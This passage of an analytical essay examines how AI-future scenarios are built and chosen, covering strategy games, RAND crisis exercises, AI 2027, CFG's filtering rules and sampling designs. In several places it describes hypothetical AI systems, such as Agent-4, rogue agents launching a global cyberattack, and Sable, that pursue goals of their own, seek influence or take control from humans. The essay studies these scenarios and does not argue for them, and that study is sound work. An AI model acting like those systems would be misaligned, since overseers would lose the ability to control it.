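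The set-up explains much of this. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. Military, cyber and diplomatic power all count towards victory, so governments have a reason to accumulate it. When the parties sign an agreement, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it will comply or try to cheat. This reminds every player that cheating is an option, though they might have thought of it anyway.

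These rules make a race likely but don't determine everything that happens in it. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning together, although nobody had told them to. In some games, players paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, and this often prevented a catastrophe. But no team that was ready to deploy such an AI ever held back because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Because the rules allowed teams to hold back, the fact that none did is evidence of how people play the game, but it is weaker evidence of how real companies would act, since they would have to live with the consequences.

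The designers chose fast AI progress partly so that players would leave thinking that AI might advance faster than they had expected, and partly to keep the geopolitical situation familiar throughout the game. They did not intend it as an accurate forecast, but by 2024 they had found it more accurate than they had expected. A choice made for teaching can therefore turn out to be close to reality, but no one can tell from the games alone whether it will.

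Gruetzemacher and colleagues report other sources of bias. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the reflections and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions. They also exchanged lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, and players who already expect a race may start one sooner.

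Large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft have their own teams in the game, but start-ups appear only as outside shocks. The facilitators later recognised that start-ups were producing many of the best systems. They had tried adding other kinds of teams in early versions, but those without advanced AI research or direct authority over it had little effect on the outcome. That result also depends on the rules, since a game about research capacity gives little power to teams that lack it.

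A 2023 version of the game could help to separate the effects of the rules from those of the players. It added a "policy tree", based on newer research into how governments might regulate advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their analysis, so their finding that government players were slow and unimaginative comes entirely from games without it. If similar groups played both versions and the governments acted earlier with the policy tree, a lack of options would explain part of the original finding. Another version could stop rewarding teams for accumulating power. If players still raced, the scoring could not be the main cause of the racing.

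The paper mostly reports frequencies with phrases such as "in most games" rather than counts. Even exact counts would apply only to this game and its players, and the sample of 43 games would also limit what could be concluded statistically.

### Games that open in a crisis

The Infinite Potential games use what RAND calls the "Day After" method. Players face a plausible crisis and have to work out what it means and how to respond. The crisis has already begun when the game starts, so it doesn't depend on what the players would have done to prevent it.

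RAND held its 26 games about loss of control between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios concerned energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and another was "Business and Civil Society". A second RAND report also covers 26 games, held from April 2025 to May 2026, but these used only two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". Because the reports share a scenario and their dates overlap, some games may appear in both, and the combined total may be less than 52.

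A smaller exercise shows how a fixed opening can be useful. RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times, with players acting as senior American security officials after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. They concluded that the government would need to identify the attacker quickly. This advice is useful even if such an attack is unlikely, because officials would need to know who was responsible however rarely attacks occur.

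In nearly all of the 26 economic games, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. They had already received a scenario about severe disruption, and the two-hour sessions usually had ten to 16 people. Their agreement shows that different groups saw the same weakness in the safety net, but it doesn't amount to 26 independent estimates of how likely mass unemployment is.

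### The case for one detailed path

A single detailed story can still be a good way to test a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals for handling AGI fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether each government and company would act that way given its interests, which are questions a vague proposal can leave unanswered.

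A government might, for example, plan to retrain workers displaced by AI, because workers displaced by earlier technologies found new kinds of jobs. Someone writing a scenario in which AI can do all knowledge work has to specify which jobs are left, whether there are enough of them, and how long it takes automated researchers to build robots that can do those jobs too. The goal of beating China to AGI raises a similar difficulty. If the United States wins by a year, the writer must decide whether it spends that year attacking China's AI projects, selling China access or waiting for China to catch up.

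The group also found a gap in its own plan while writing a scenario about how the American government should act. It wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that a reliable agreement would need ways of checking compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. The group went back and added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. This also changed the group's actual policy priorities.

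This kind of test can work with one path because its purpose is to check whether a plan could succeed at all. Supporters who can't write even one plausible story in which the plan solves the hard problems have good reason to doubt it, but writing one shows only that the plan meets a minimum standard. The AI Futures Project compares such a story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand before awarding a contract but which isn't enough to win it.

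A single path can also make a useful policy look worthless. The group asks what legal liability for AI companies would achieve in *AI 2027*. In that story, an American company called OpenBrain uses a system named Agent-4 to speed up its AI research fiftyfold in 2027, without knowing whether the system shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Liability does little to resolve this dilemma. One could reply that it might matter a great deal in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI and the courts still function. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply and counts the resulting argument about which future is more plausible among the benefits of the method.

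The dates in *AI 2027* show how improbable even a carefully researched path may be. Under one modeller's settings, the group's corrected forecasting model put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at about 30%. In the story, that milestone comes before Agent-4, so the chance of the full schedule must be lower. METR estimated a doubling of pace at Anthropic, far short of the story's fiftyfold speedup. The two figures measure different things, and the story's deadline has not yet passed, but meeting it would require extremely rapid further acceleration.

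The AI Futures Project says anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest risk of scenario writing. Writers who describe one future in great detail find it easier to imagine than others, and may overestimate its likelihood. They may also become more confident while passing over parts of the story they don't understand. It is awkward to show in a narrative how sure the author is of each event, so readers can waste time on details that don't affect the conclusion. The group recommends notes and outside reviewers, and plans to write more scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

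Requiring everyone in a story to follow their interests also affects which paths get written. One reader of the post objected that political leaders often act on pride or impulse, and that a public insult could change American AI policy without changing the country's interests. The group allows people to act against their interests if the writer explains why. But impulsive decisions are harder to justify than sensible ones, so a writer who applies the rule strictly will probably include too few impulsive decisions.

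### When almost all paths share an ending

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different defence of telling a single story. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) contains a story in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say they do not expect events to follow this path. They compare the future to the weather, whose details nobody can predict a month ahead. But they argue that an ending is predictable if almost all paths lead to it.

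They also explain that they set the start of the story as early as possible because the near future is easier to write about, not because they were sure that such a situation would arise soon. They suggest that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing, but they lacked the time and space. They expect the real future to contain strange details that would look implausible in a story, so they describe their version as "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

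They offer three other openings. In one, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces AI with much more general intelligence. In another, progress stalls for years until researchers find a better algorithm. In the third, AI improves gradually and people keep patching its faults, until AI systems acting together are powerful enough to take control from humans.

The argument is logically valid because, in the weighting formula, the overall share of an outcome is an average of its chances from the different starts. If ruin has a chance of between 95% and 99% from every start, the average must also lie in that range, whatever the weights. A biased choice of starts could then shift the result by four percentage points at most, so a shared ending would largely solve the problem of scenario selection bias.

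One story can provide almost no evidence that other paths share its ending. The three alternative openings add evidence only if someone follows them to the end without deciding the result in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their case depends on the general arguments in the first part of their book, and that the story is an illustration.

They invite sceptics to write their own detailed stories with good endings. In their experience, such stories make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The challenge is fair, but it shows that the disagreement is about which assumptions are realistic. If a judge rejects every story in which alignment is easy, the remaining stories will end badly. Their shared ending then follows from the judge's view of alignment and is not separate evidence for it. A sceptic who accepts only stories with easy alignment would produce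 an equally misleading agreement.

A fair test would vary the difficulty of alignment. Researchers on both sides would agree in advance on a list of factors, perhaps including the speed of progress, the number of developers, early accidents and government responses, and on what counts as ruin and as a plausible next step. The organisers would then draw starting scenarios at random, and writers or players with different views would continue each one without knowing which result the organisers expected. Some teams should search deliberately for good endings, but their stories should be left out of the count because they were not drawn at random.

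Suppose every path in the random sample ended in ruin. The largest share of exceptions still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, would be:

| Paths sampled, all ending in ruin | Share of exceptions could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

These limits are the shares of exceptions at which a random sample would have a 5% chance of containing none. For ten paths, the limit is about 26%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. A hundred stories would be much stronger evidence than ten, but only if they were drawn at random and their endings were independent. A hundred stories by one author may all rest on the same assumption about alignment, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

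The researchers should also report the results separately for easy, moderate and hard alignment. If ruin were common in all three groups, sceptics would have to reconsider. If it were common only when alignment was hard, the conclusion would depend on the weight given to that condition, which is the question the shared ending was supposed to avoid.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a few narrow and fragile paths lead to a good future, so the earlier tabletop game, in which an international pause let the humans win easily, is not a clear counterexample to their view. Their book's title is also about what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI, and a lasting pause could prevent anyone from building it. Anyone testing their view would therefore have to specify whether to count futures in which nobody builds such an AI. Counting them could greatly change the share of futures that end in ruin,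 even if nobody's view of the technology changed.

### A gap in the climate scenarios

Climate researchers have compared published scenarios with a much larger set of possibilities. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published emissions scenarios built around four main storylines. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) examined how well the assumptions in these storylines fitted together. They used judgments about how each development encourages or hinders the others to score every combination of developments for internal consistency.

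The four storylines differed widely in consistency. The comparison also showed that the IPCC's set under-represented futures in which development relies heavily on carbon-intensive energy. This doesn't prove that the IPCC's emissions figures were too low, because a consistent future is not necessarily a probable one. But anyone who used the set to test a climate policy would have tested it against too few futures with continued heavy fossil fuel use.

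## Choosing what may vary and ruling out combinations

Researchers could find the gap in the climate scenarios only because they had a list of the combinations the set might have included. A study of AI futures needs such a list from the start. To make one, researchers have to decide which factors may vary and which combinations to rule out. Later steps can't fix a bad choice in either decision. For example, if nobody lists the theft of an AI model as a factor, no method of sampling starting conditions will produce a run that begins with such a theft.

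A missing factor still takes a value, which is the same in every run and is usually the one the researchers took for granted.

### Two axes or many factors

Participants in many scenario workshops pick the two uncertainties they consider most important, draw them as crossing axes, and write one story for each of the four corners. For AI, the axes could be the speed of progress (fast or gradual) and the number of leading developers (one or several). Four stories are easy to remember, and the method works well if two factors determine most of what matters.

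The trouble comes from the questions that are not on an axis. Suppose seven other yes-or-no questions matter, such as whether anyone knows how to align advanced AI. Each corner then contains 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the author picks one, often without noticing. If AI is misaligned in both stories with fast progress and aligned in both stories with gradual progress, readers will conclude that speed is dangerous, even though they can't tell whether speed or misalignment caused the harm.

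Morphological analysis keeps all the factors. Analysts list them and the states each can take, form every combination of one state per factor, and then apply a consistency filter to remove the combinations they think cannot occur. Researchers then choose their runs from the remaining combinations.

### Judging pairs instead of whole futures

A study with 14 factors and three states each has 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969 combinations, too many for anyone to read through. Analysts therefore judge two states at a time and ask whether both could be true in the same future. Fourteen factors form 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs, and each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, which makes 91 × 9 = 819 judgments. At one minute each, these take about 14 hours, whereas judging every combination would take nine years without a break.

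The method saves so much time because each judgment covers many futures. Ruling out one pair of states, rightly or wrongly, removes every combination that contains it. That is 531,441 futures, or one ninth of the total.

How strict the experts are also matters more than they may realise. Each complete future contains 91 pairs and survives only if the experts accept all of them. If they rule out one pair in 20 at random, on average 0.95⁹¹ of the futures survive, or about 0.9%, which leaves some 45,000. If they rule out one pair in ten, about 330 are left. Two panels that agree about AI on almost everything else could therefore end up with very different sets of futures if one is readier to call something impossible.

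Checking only pairs of states can also miss a contradiction. For example, a scenario might put company A ahead of company B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. Analysts have to look for such cases separately, and 14 factors with three states each give 9,828 triples to check.

### A morphological study of AI risk

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies morphological analysis to AI. Its 14 factors include the speed of the transition to advanced AI, race dynamics and international governance. The paper gives the number of states as 47, but its multiplication and its table of results each contain 46.

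They then surveyed people with varying levels of expertise, from AI companies, universities, government and online forums on AI alignment. They received 79 responses on how likely each state was and 42 on how much impact it would have. They suggest fewer people answered the impact questions because these required more speculation.

| State | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (a sudden jump in AI capability) | 0.88 | 0.45 |
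| AI arms race | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| AI that seeks influence | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Advanced AI within 20 years | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| First developed in the US or Europe | 0.20 | 0.78 |

Fast takeoff had the highest impact of all 46 states but a likelihood below one half. A team that kept only the likeliest state of each factor would have dropped it. The likelihoods come from a 2022 survey, so they reflect opinion at that time and are not current estimates.

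These ratings are not probabilities. The three possible arrival dates exclude one another, yet their likelihoods add up to 1.51. Kilian and colleagues told participants to rate each state independently and planned to deal with connections between states later, when pairing them.

However, they gave each pair of states the average of its two ratings, which doesn't show whether the states fit together. A fast takeoff combined with advanced AI within 20 years gets a likelihood of about 0.44. So does a fast takeoff combined with advanced AI more than 40 years away, although the survey ratings for those two states tended strongly in opposite directions.

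It is also unclear how much the consistency filter removed. The paper reports 1,120 pairs left after removing redundant and inconsistent ones, but 46 states in 14 factors can form at most 981 distinct pairs across factors, so the total must include repeats or pairs within a single factor.

Finally, an algorithm grouped pairs with similar ratings, and the researchers built four futures from the groups. The only one with a fast takeoff, "Emergence", takes place in Asia, while the other three centre on the West. Participants considered the West by far the most likely place for advanced AI to appear, so a fast takeoff there is an obvious case to examine. It is probably missing because the method grouped high-impact states together, and participants rated Asia's impact much higher than the West's. Although the study began with 15 million combinations, none of the four scenarios would let an American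 official test a plan against a fast takeoff at home.

### From 25 factors to nine

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank behind *The future of AI*, has published an unusually full account of how it chose its scenarios. Its team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI policy, investment or research. It then kept nine that it considered as independent of one another as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question:

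- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI agents speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold?
- Does anyone know how to keep AI systems to their developers' goals once people can no longer judge the systems' work?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage in AI?
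- Is one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, made a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced AI?
- Is a very large model open-weight, so that anyone can download and run it?
- Are the guardrails in closed models and biological design tools good enough to prevent large-scale misuse?

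Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations, whereas 25 would have given more than 33 million.

The thresholds also determine which futures count as different in the study. An American lead of one week and a lead of 11 months are the same state in this list, though a government could do far more with the longer one. A twofold speedup in research from AI, close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, counts as no automation.

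CFG gives reasons for dropping 13 of the other 16 factors. It classed three as "downstream", meaning they mostly follow from the nine it kept. Job losses, for instance, depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. This is a sensible reason not to vary a factor, provided researchers still record it as an outcome. CFG classed the other ten as "upstream" because they matter mainly by changing one or more of the nine. These include a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off AI chips, and a sudden take-off, in which a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month.

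An upstream factor can safely be left out if it affects the outcome only through the factors on the list. To check this, researchers can hold the listed factors constant and ask whether the omitted factor could still change the outcome.

A sudden takeoff fails this test. CFG left it out because it mostly makes misalignment more likely, and alignment is already on the list, but it also takes away the time to react. Two futures could have the same nine answers, including misaligned AI and automated research, while superintelligence arrives after two years in one and three weeks in the other. A plan for emergency inspections that takes six months to set up could work only in the first, but the two futures are identical on this list. The omission is serious because Kilian's participants gave a fast takeoff the highest impact in their survey.

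Taiwan is a less clear-cut case. An invasion could slow AI development and intensify the race between the United States and China, and the nine factors capture part of that. They don't capture the war itself, which may leave governments little attention for AI safety. The invasion returned at the writing stage, in CFG's "Arms race" scenario, where China invades Taiwan in one ending and an uneasy balance holds in another. But that invasion follows years of rivalry over AI. A war that began for other reasons, while AI was improving slowly, would need a separate scenario, and a team that had kept Taiwan on its list would have been more likely to write one.

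### From 512 combinations to 210

CFG next discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It looked at pairs and triples of factors, and published four rules. They affect separate groups of factors, so the number of remaining combinations is easy to work out:

- The question about office tasks appears in no rule, which leaves both of its answers.
- Automated research, alignment and government rivalry have eight combinations. Two rules leave five.
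- The front-runner, the American lead and the international agreement have eight combinations. One rule leaves seven.
- Open-weight models and guardrails have four combinations. One rule leaves three.

This leaves 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210 combinations, or 41% of the original 512. The next table shows how many combinations would return if CFG dropped one rule and kept the other three.

| Combination removed | CFG's reason | Combinations that would return |
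|---|---|---|
| No automated research, alignment unsolved | Alignment is a less critical concern without highly capable AI | 42 |
| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead, no agreement | The first two cannot both be true without an agreement | 30 |
| Powerful open-weight models with one of the two answers on guardrails | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy | 70 |
| Government rivalry, no automated research | AI would probably not become a security priority | 42 |

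Only the rule about the front-runner excludes combinations on the grounds that they are impossible, and it depends on what counts as a "narrow" American lead. CFG's list of factors defines this as a lead of less than a year, but its explanation of the rule defines it as at least a year. Under the second definition, an American company could be a year ahead of everyone without contradiction. Under the first, an American front-runner would be contradictory, but a Chinese one would still be possible. If CFG had applied only this rule, 448 combinations would have remained.

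Together, the rules also make fast progress more common in the set. AI research is automated in half of the 512 combinations but in 168 (80%) of the 210 that remain, because two of the rules remove only futures without automation. Sampling evenly from the 210 would therefore give automated research a weight of 80% because of the rules, not because of any evidence about AI.

The rule on alignment also allows a future without automated research only if someone has solved alignment. Taken literally, this excludes the world as it was in April 2025, when CFG finished its work, because there was neither automated research nor a solution to alignment. CFG probably meant that whether alignment is solved doesn't matter in a future without automated research.

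The rule on rivalry conflicts with one of CFG's own stories. In "Arms race", both governments launch secret national AI projects in 2026, but AI agents dramatically speed up research only in late 2027 or 2028. The story therefore seems to spend at least a year in a combination that the rule forbids. This can happen because a yes-or-no factor records only whether something occurs by the end, so a combination that is implausible as an end state may still occur along the way.

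### Open-weight models and misuse

CFG explains that it left out the combination of powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because futures with misuse are more relevant to policy and CFG wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. However, the code printed beside this explanation instead removes open-weight models combined with *inadequate* guardrails, the futures where misuse should be most common. Both versions remove one of four combinations, so the total is 210 either way, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

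| | No rule | Rule as explained | Rule as coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total combinations | 280 | 210 | 210 |
| With powerful open-weight models | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Share of these with inadequate guardrails | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Same share without such models | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose an analyst samples from the set and looks for a link between open-weight models and misuse. With the rule as CFG explains it, every future with powerful open-weight models has inadequate guardrails, while only half of the other futures do, so open-weight models look extremely dangerous. With the rule as coded, they look perfectly safe. Without either rule, there is no link. The filter creates the entire effect, so no number of runs could show whether releasing such models is wise.

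The guardrails factor is also a poor measure of this kind of misuse. It covers closed models and biological design tools, and good guardrails on a closed model don't stop criminals who have downloaded an open one.

The published stories are less one-sided than the rule. In "Decentralised mayhem", people strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and a wave of cyberattacks follows. In "A bright winter", open models keep prices low and cause no disaster, though companies there mostly release older or smaller models, which may not count as powerful. CFG concludes that open-weight models encourage innovation and prevent the concentration of power, but that they need strong defences against misuse. This may well be good advice, but support for it has to come from evidence about real models, because CFG decided in advance which futures with open-weight models to consider.

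A set of scenarios chosen for relevance, like the Government Office for Science's narratives, can be used to test a plan, such as one for a country's cyber defences, but not to estimate how often open models lead to harm.

### Ten endings from five openings

CFG grouped the remaining combinations with similar stories into ten main narratives. It had expected about ten because more would overwhelm readers. If a change in one factor didn't alter what a story meant for decision-makers, the team merged that variation into another story, and it accepts that this lost some nuance.

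The later step from ten stories to five mostly changed the presentation. While drafting, the team noticed that some stories had the same early years, so it gave them a common opening that splits at a decisive event. The published study has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Plateau", for example, both endings follow the same events until 2027, when a company gambles on a record-breaking training run. The run disappoints in one ending and succeeds in the other.

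CFG revised its ten original narratives into the ten endings after consulting 20 outside experts and following the news. At first it assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that countries might settle into a long, tense rivalry instead, and this became the second ending of "Arms race".

The ten futures have only five different openings. The set therefore shows how one event can separate two futures, but it covers differences in the early years less well.

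*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also ends up resembling the two-axis method it set out to improve on. It plots its five scenarios by speed of progress and concentration of development, two dimensions it describes as "not precisely defined". The chart is a useful guide, but it hides the other factors that differ between the scenarios, including alignment and international agreements.

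### Scoring how factors affect one another

A filter based on pairs treats each pair as either possible or impossible. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, instead scores how one state affects another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The scores are based on information from experts, stakeholders or published research, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* by ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart group that develops the method.

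The following scores are invented and cover three factors with two states each. A positive score favours the state at the top of the column, and a negative score favours its opposite.

| If the future has | High rivalry | Agreement | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rivalry | | −2 | +1 |
| Low rivalry | | +2 | −1 |
| Agreement | −1 | | −2 |
| No agreement | +2 | | +2 |
| Fast progress | +2 | −1 | |
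| Slow progress | −1 | +1 | |

The algorithm takes each combination in turn and adds up the scores that each factor receives from the other two. A combination is consistent if every total favours the state that the combination already has. (With more than two states per factor, each state gets its own total, and the one in the combination must have the highest.)

Take high rivalry, no agreement and fast progress:

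Rivalry: 2 + 2 = +4, which favours high rivalry.

Agreement: −2 − 1 = −3, which favours no agreement.

Progress: 1 + 2 = +3, which favours fast progress.

All three match, so this future, a race, is consistent. The combination of low rivalry, an agreement and slow progress is also consistent, with totals of −2, +3 and −3. The other six combinations fail. For example, slow progress with high rivalry and no agreement fails because the total for progress is +3, which means the other two factors favor fast progress.

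Real studies use the same method with more factors. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary country, Somewhereland, where ten of the 486 combinations are consistent scenarios.

Scores have two advantages over a simple list of forbidden pairs. Weak influences can add up or cancel out, and anyone can see which score excluded a future. In the example, fast progress makes an agreement slightly less likely, with a score of −1. Another expert might believe that fast progress would frighten governments into an agreement, and score it +3. The total for an agreement in the race would then be −2 + 3 = +1, so the race would no longer be consistent and only the calm future would be left. Because a single score can remove half of the final set, researchers should repeat the calculation with the scores that dissenting experts would give.

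### Does consistency favour stable futures?

Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes the method as a way to identify "possible stable futures". Critics object that tension between the parts of a society is often a sign that it is about to change, so a filter that removes every tension will also remove the periods of change.

One of the rejected combinations in the example shows why this matters. Governments have signed an agreement and progress is slow, but rivalry is still high. The totals for rivalry and agreement are −2 and −1, so both factors are under pressure to change. What happens next depends on which gives way first:

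- If rivalry fades, the result is the calm future, which is consistent.
- If the agreement collapses, high rivalry and the lack of an agreement push progress to speed up, and the result is the race.

The filter discards the moment when a policy could make the most difference. The two remaining futures show where events may settle, but not how they get there or that an early event could determine which one occurs.

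Supporters of the method can reply that a scenario for a distant year should usually describe a stable combination, because an unstable one doesn't last. They can also relax the filter. In the example, the worst mismatch in the fragile agreement is two points, and each of the other five rejected futures has a mismatch of at least three, so a tolerance of two points would bring back only the fragile agreement. Weimer-Jehle's book covers scenarios with small inconsistencies and shows how to add a shock, such as a global economic crisis, to the table of scores. It lists the reliance on consistency and the assumption of stable trends among the method's limitations.

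The method can widen a set of scenarios as well as narrow it. Schweizer and Kriegler used it to find the futures missing from the IPCC's storylines.

The reply about distant years is less convincing for AI than for energy systems, which change slowly. An agreement that takes two years to collapse could last through the whole period in which people decide how to build superintelligence. A reasonable compromise is to require consistency in end states but not in starting conditions. A game or model can begin in an unstable situation, and running it will show where that situation leads.

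### Recording what was cut and putting it back

Researchers should record every factor and combination they remove, why they removed it, and how many combinations that eliminates. Readers could find the conflict between CFG's explanation and its code only because CFG published both. A team should also write a short program that applies its rules and lists the surviving combinations. Someone reading that list would quickly notice that every open-weight future had the same answer on guardrails.

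The record should use separate labels for different reasons:

- *Impossible* combinations contradict a definition or a known fact. Researchers can delete these.
- *Unlikely* combinations should stay in the space with a low target weight. Deleting them sets the weight to zero, which is a much stronger claim than most experts would make about the future of AI.
- *Uninteresting* combinations can go without a written story, but they still belong in any count. If 70 of 280 combinations are dull, a study that reports percentages has to include them or say that its percentages apply only to the other 210.

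People outside the team should then try to restore what it cut. CFG's experts improved its drafts, but reviewers reading a draft can't easily notice a future that the team discarded months earlier. They may also share the team's assumptions. CFG's reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and CFG used the projections of computing power from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own.

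In a more demanding check, the team would give outsiders a random sample of discarded combinations mixed with some it had kept, without saying which were which. The outsiders would try to write a short account of how each combination could come about. If they succeeded with a discarded one, the team would have to restore it or explain what was wrong with the account. Suppose the outsiders tried 30 of the 302 combinations that CFG's rules remove and could not explain any of them. Up to about 10% of the discarded combinations could still be possible, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they could explain half of the 30, the filter would mainly reflect what the team had been able to imagine.

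The outsiders should also see the discarded factors and look for one that could change the outcome even if all the listed factors stayed the same. Restoring a yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so a team can't restore them all. CFG could have added the sudden take-off and still had only 1,024 combinations before applying its filter.

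## Sampling starting conditions

CFG's filter left 210 combinations of starting conditions, still far more than anyone could write up as stories or play as games. Many teams pick which ones to run by hand. Feldkamp and colleagues consider choosing by hand suitable for exploring a few meaningful futures, but not the whole space systematically. For that, researchers use an experimental design, a rule that picks the combinations.

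### Changing one factor at a time

The simplest design starts from a central case, usually the team's best guess. The team sets one factor to its lowest value and then to its highest, returns it to the centre, and moves to the next. With ten factors, this takes 21 runs, including the central case.

Changing one factor at a time misses cases where several factors are extreme at once. With three factors, the possible combinations form a cube with the central case in the middle, and the runs can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the runs lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills only about half of it. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) introduced this geometric argument, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) extends it to ten factors, where the sphere fills 0.25%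 of the space.

| Number of factors | Share of the space inside the sphere | Share with every factor in the middle 80% of its range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 64% |
| 3 | 52% | 51% |
| 5 | 16% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 11% |

The runs form a cross inside the sphere, so 0.25% overstates how much of the space they cover, although any finite set of runs is only a set of points and fills no volume. The figure is easier to interpret as a probability. A combination drawn at random from ten factors has a 99.75% chance of lying outside the sphere, where this design never samples.

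The last column shows what happens when a team trims the top and bottom 10% from each factor's range because the extremes look unrealistic. With ten factors, only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the combinations remain.

Changing one starting condition at a time leaves combinations untested, which matters when factors interact. Suppose that in the central case, AI research is not automated and alignment is solved. Automating research may do little harm while alignment is solved, and leaving alignment unsolved may do little harm while AI is still weak. A team that tests each change separately will conclude that neither factor matters much, and will never simulate the dangerous future in which research is automated and alignment is unsolved. Changing one factor at a time is enough if the effects add up, but researchers seldom know in advance whether they do.

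Saltelli and colleagues give several reasons why modellers still vary one factor at a time. Modellers trust their central case, and when only one factor has changed, they know what caused the change in the result. Changing many factors at once is more likely to crash the model, although this is also a good way to find its errors. A thorough analysis may also produce a range of results too wide to please whoever commissioned it.

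### Grids and random draws

A full grid runs every combination of factor values, so it cannot miss an interaction between the listed factors. *The Prompt War* used one for its 128 opening situations. CFG's nine yes-or-no questions would need 512 runs, which is easy for a fast computer model but would take almost ten years at one tabletop game a week. Ten factors with five values each would need 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 runs.

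A grid also uses few different values of each factor. If a 5 × 5 grid varies two factors and only one of them affects the outcome, its 25 runs test only five values of the factor that matters.

Random sampling avoids the growth in the number of runs because the team chooses how many to make. The team draws each starting condition with a probability equal to its target weight, so the sampling weights match the target weights on average. This removes the selection bias described by the weighting formula. A single sample can still differ from the target weights by chance, but a larger sample reduces this error.

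However, random draws leave gaps. A team that draws 512 times from CFG's 512 combinations, all equally likely, will miss an average of 188 of them and draw others two or three times.

To avoid missing an important group, the team can fix the number of runs from each group and reweight the results. In the invented example from the first section, the chance of a good outcome was 80% with a cautious government and 20% otherwise, and cautious governments had a target weight of 10%. If a team split 40 runs in proportion to the weights, with four cautious starts and 36 others, its estimate of the overall share of good outcomes would have a standard error (a typical error due to luck) of about 6 percentage points. The standard error for cautious governments alone would be 20 points. An equal split of 20 and 20 is better for studying cautious governments because it reduces that error to about 9 points,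 but it raises the error for the overall share to about 8.

### Latin hypercube sampling

McKay, Beckman and Conover published a method in 1979 that spreads random runs more evenly over each factor. For a study with n runs:

1. Divide the range of each factor into n slices of equal target weight.
2. For each factor separately, shuffle the numbers from 1 to n.
3. Give the first run the first number in every shuffled list, the second run the second number, and so on. These numbers are the slices for that run.
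4. Pick a random value within each slice.

Suppose a study has five runs and two factors. The leading developer's lead ranges from 0 to 20 months, divided into four-month slices, and AI speeds up research by a factor of 1 to 11, divided into slices of two. Shuffling the slices might give the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 for the lead and 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 for the speedup.

| Run | Slices | Lead | Research speedup |
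|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 2 | 9 months | 4.4 times |
| 2 | 1 and 5 | 3 months | 10.1 times |
| 3 | 5 and 3 | 17 months | 5.8 times |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 6 months | 7.5 times |
| 5 | 4 and 1 | 14 months | 2.3 times |

Every slice of each factor appears exactly once. Five ordinary random draws would achieve this for a single factor only 4% of the time.

However, no run combines a lead of over 12 months with a speedup of over seven times, the situation in which one developer could most easily extend its lead over the others. These combinations make up 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the space. A Latin hypercube sample of five runs misses them 30% of the time, compared with 42% for five ordinary random draws, so the method helps but doesn't guarantee that every combination is covered.

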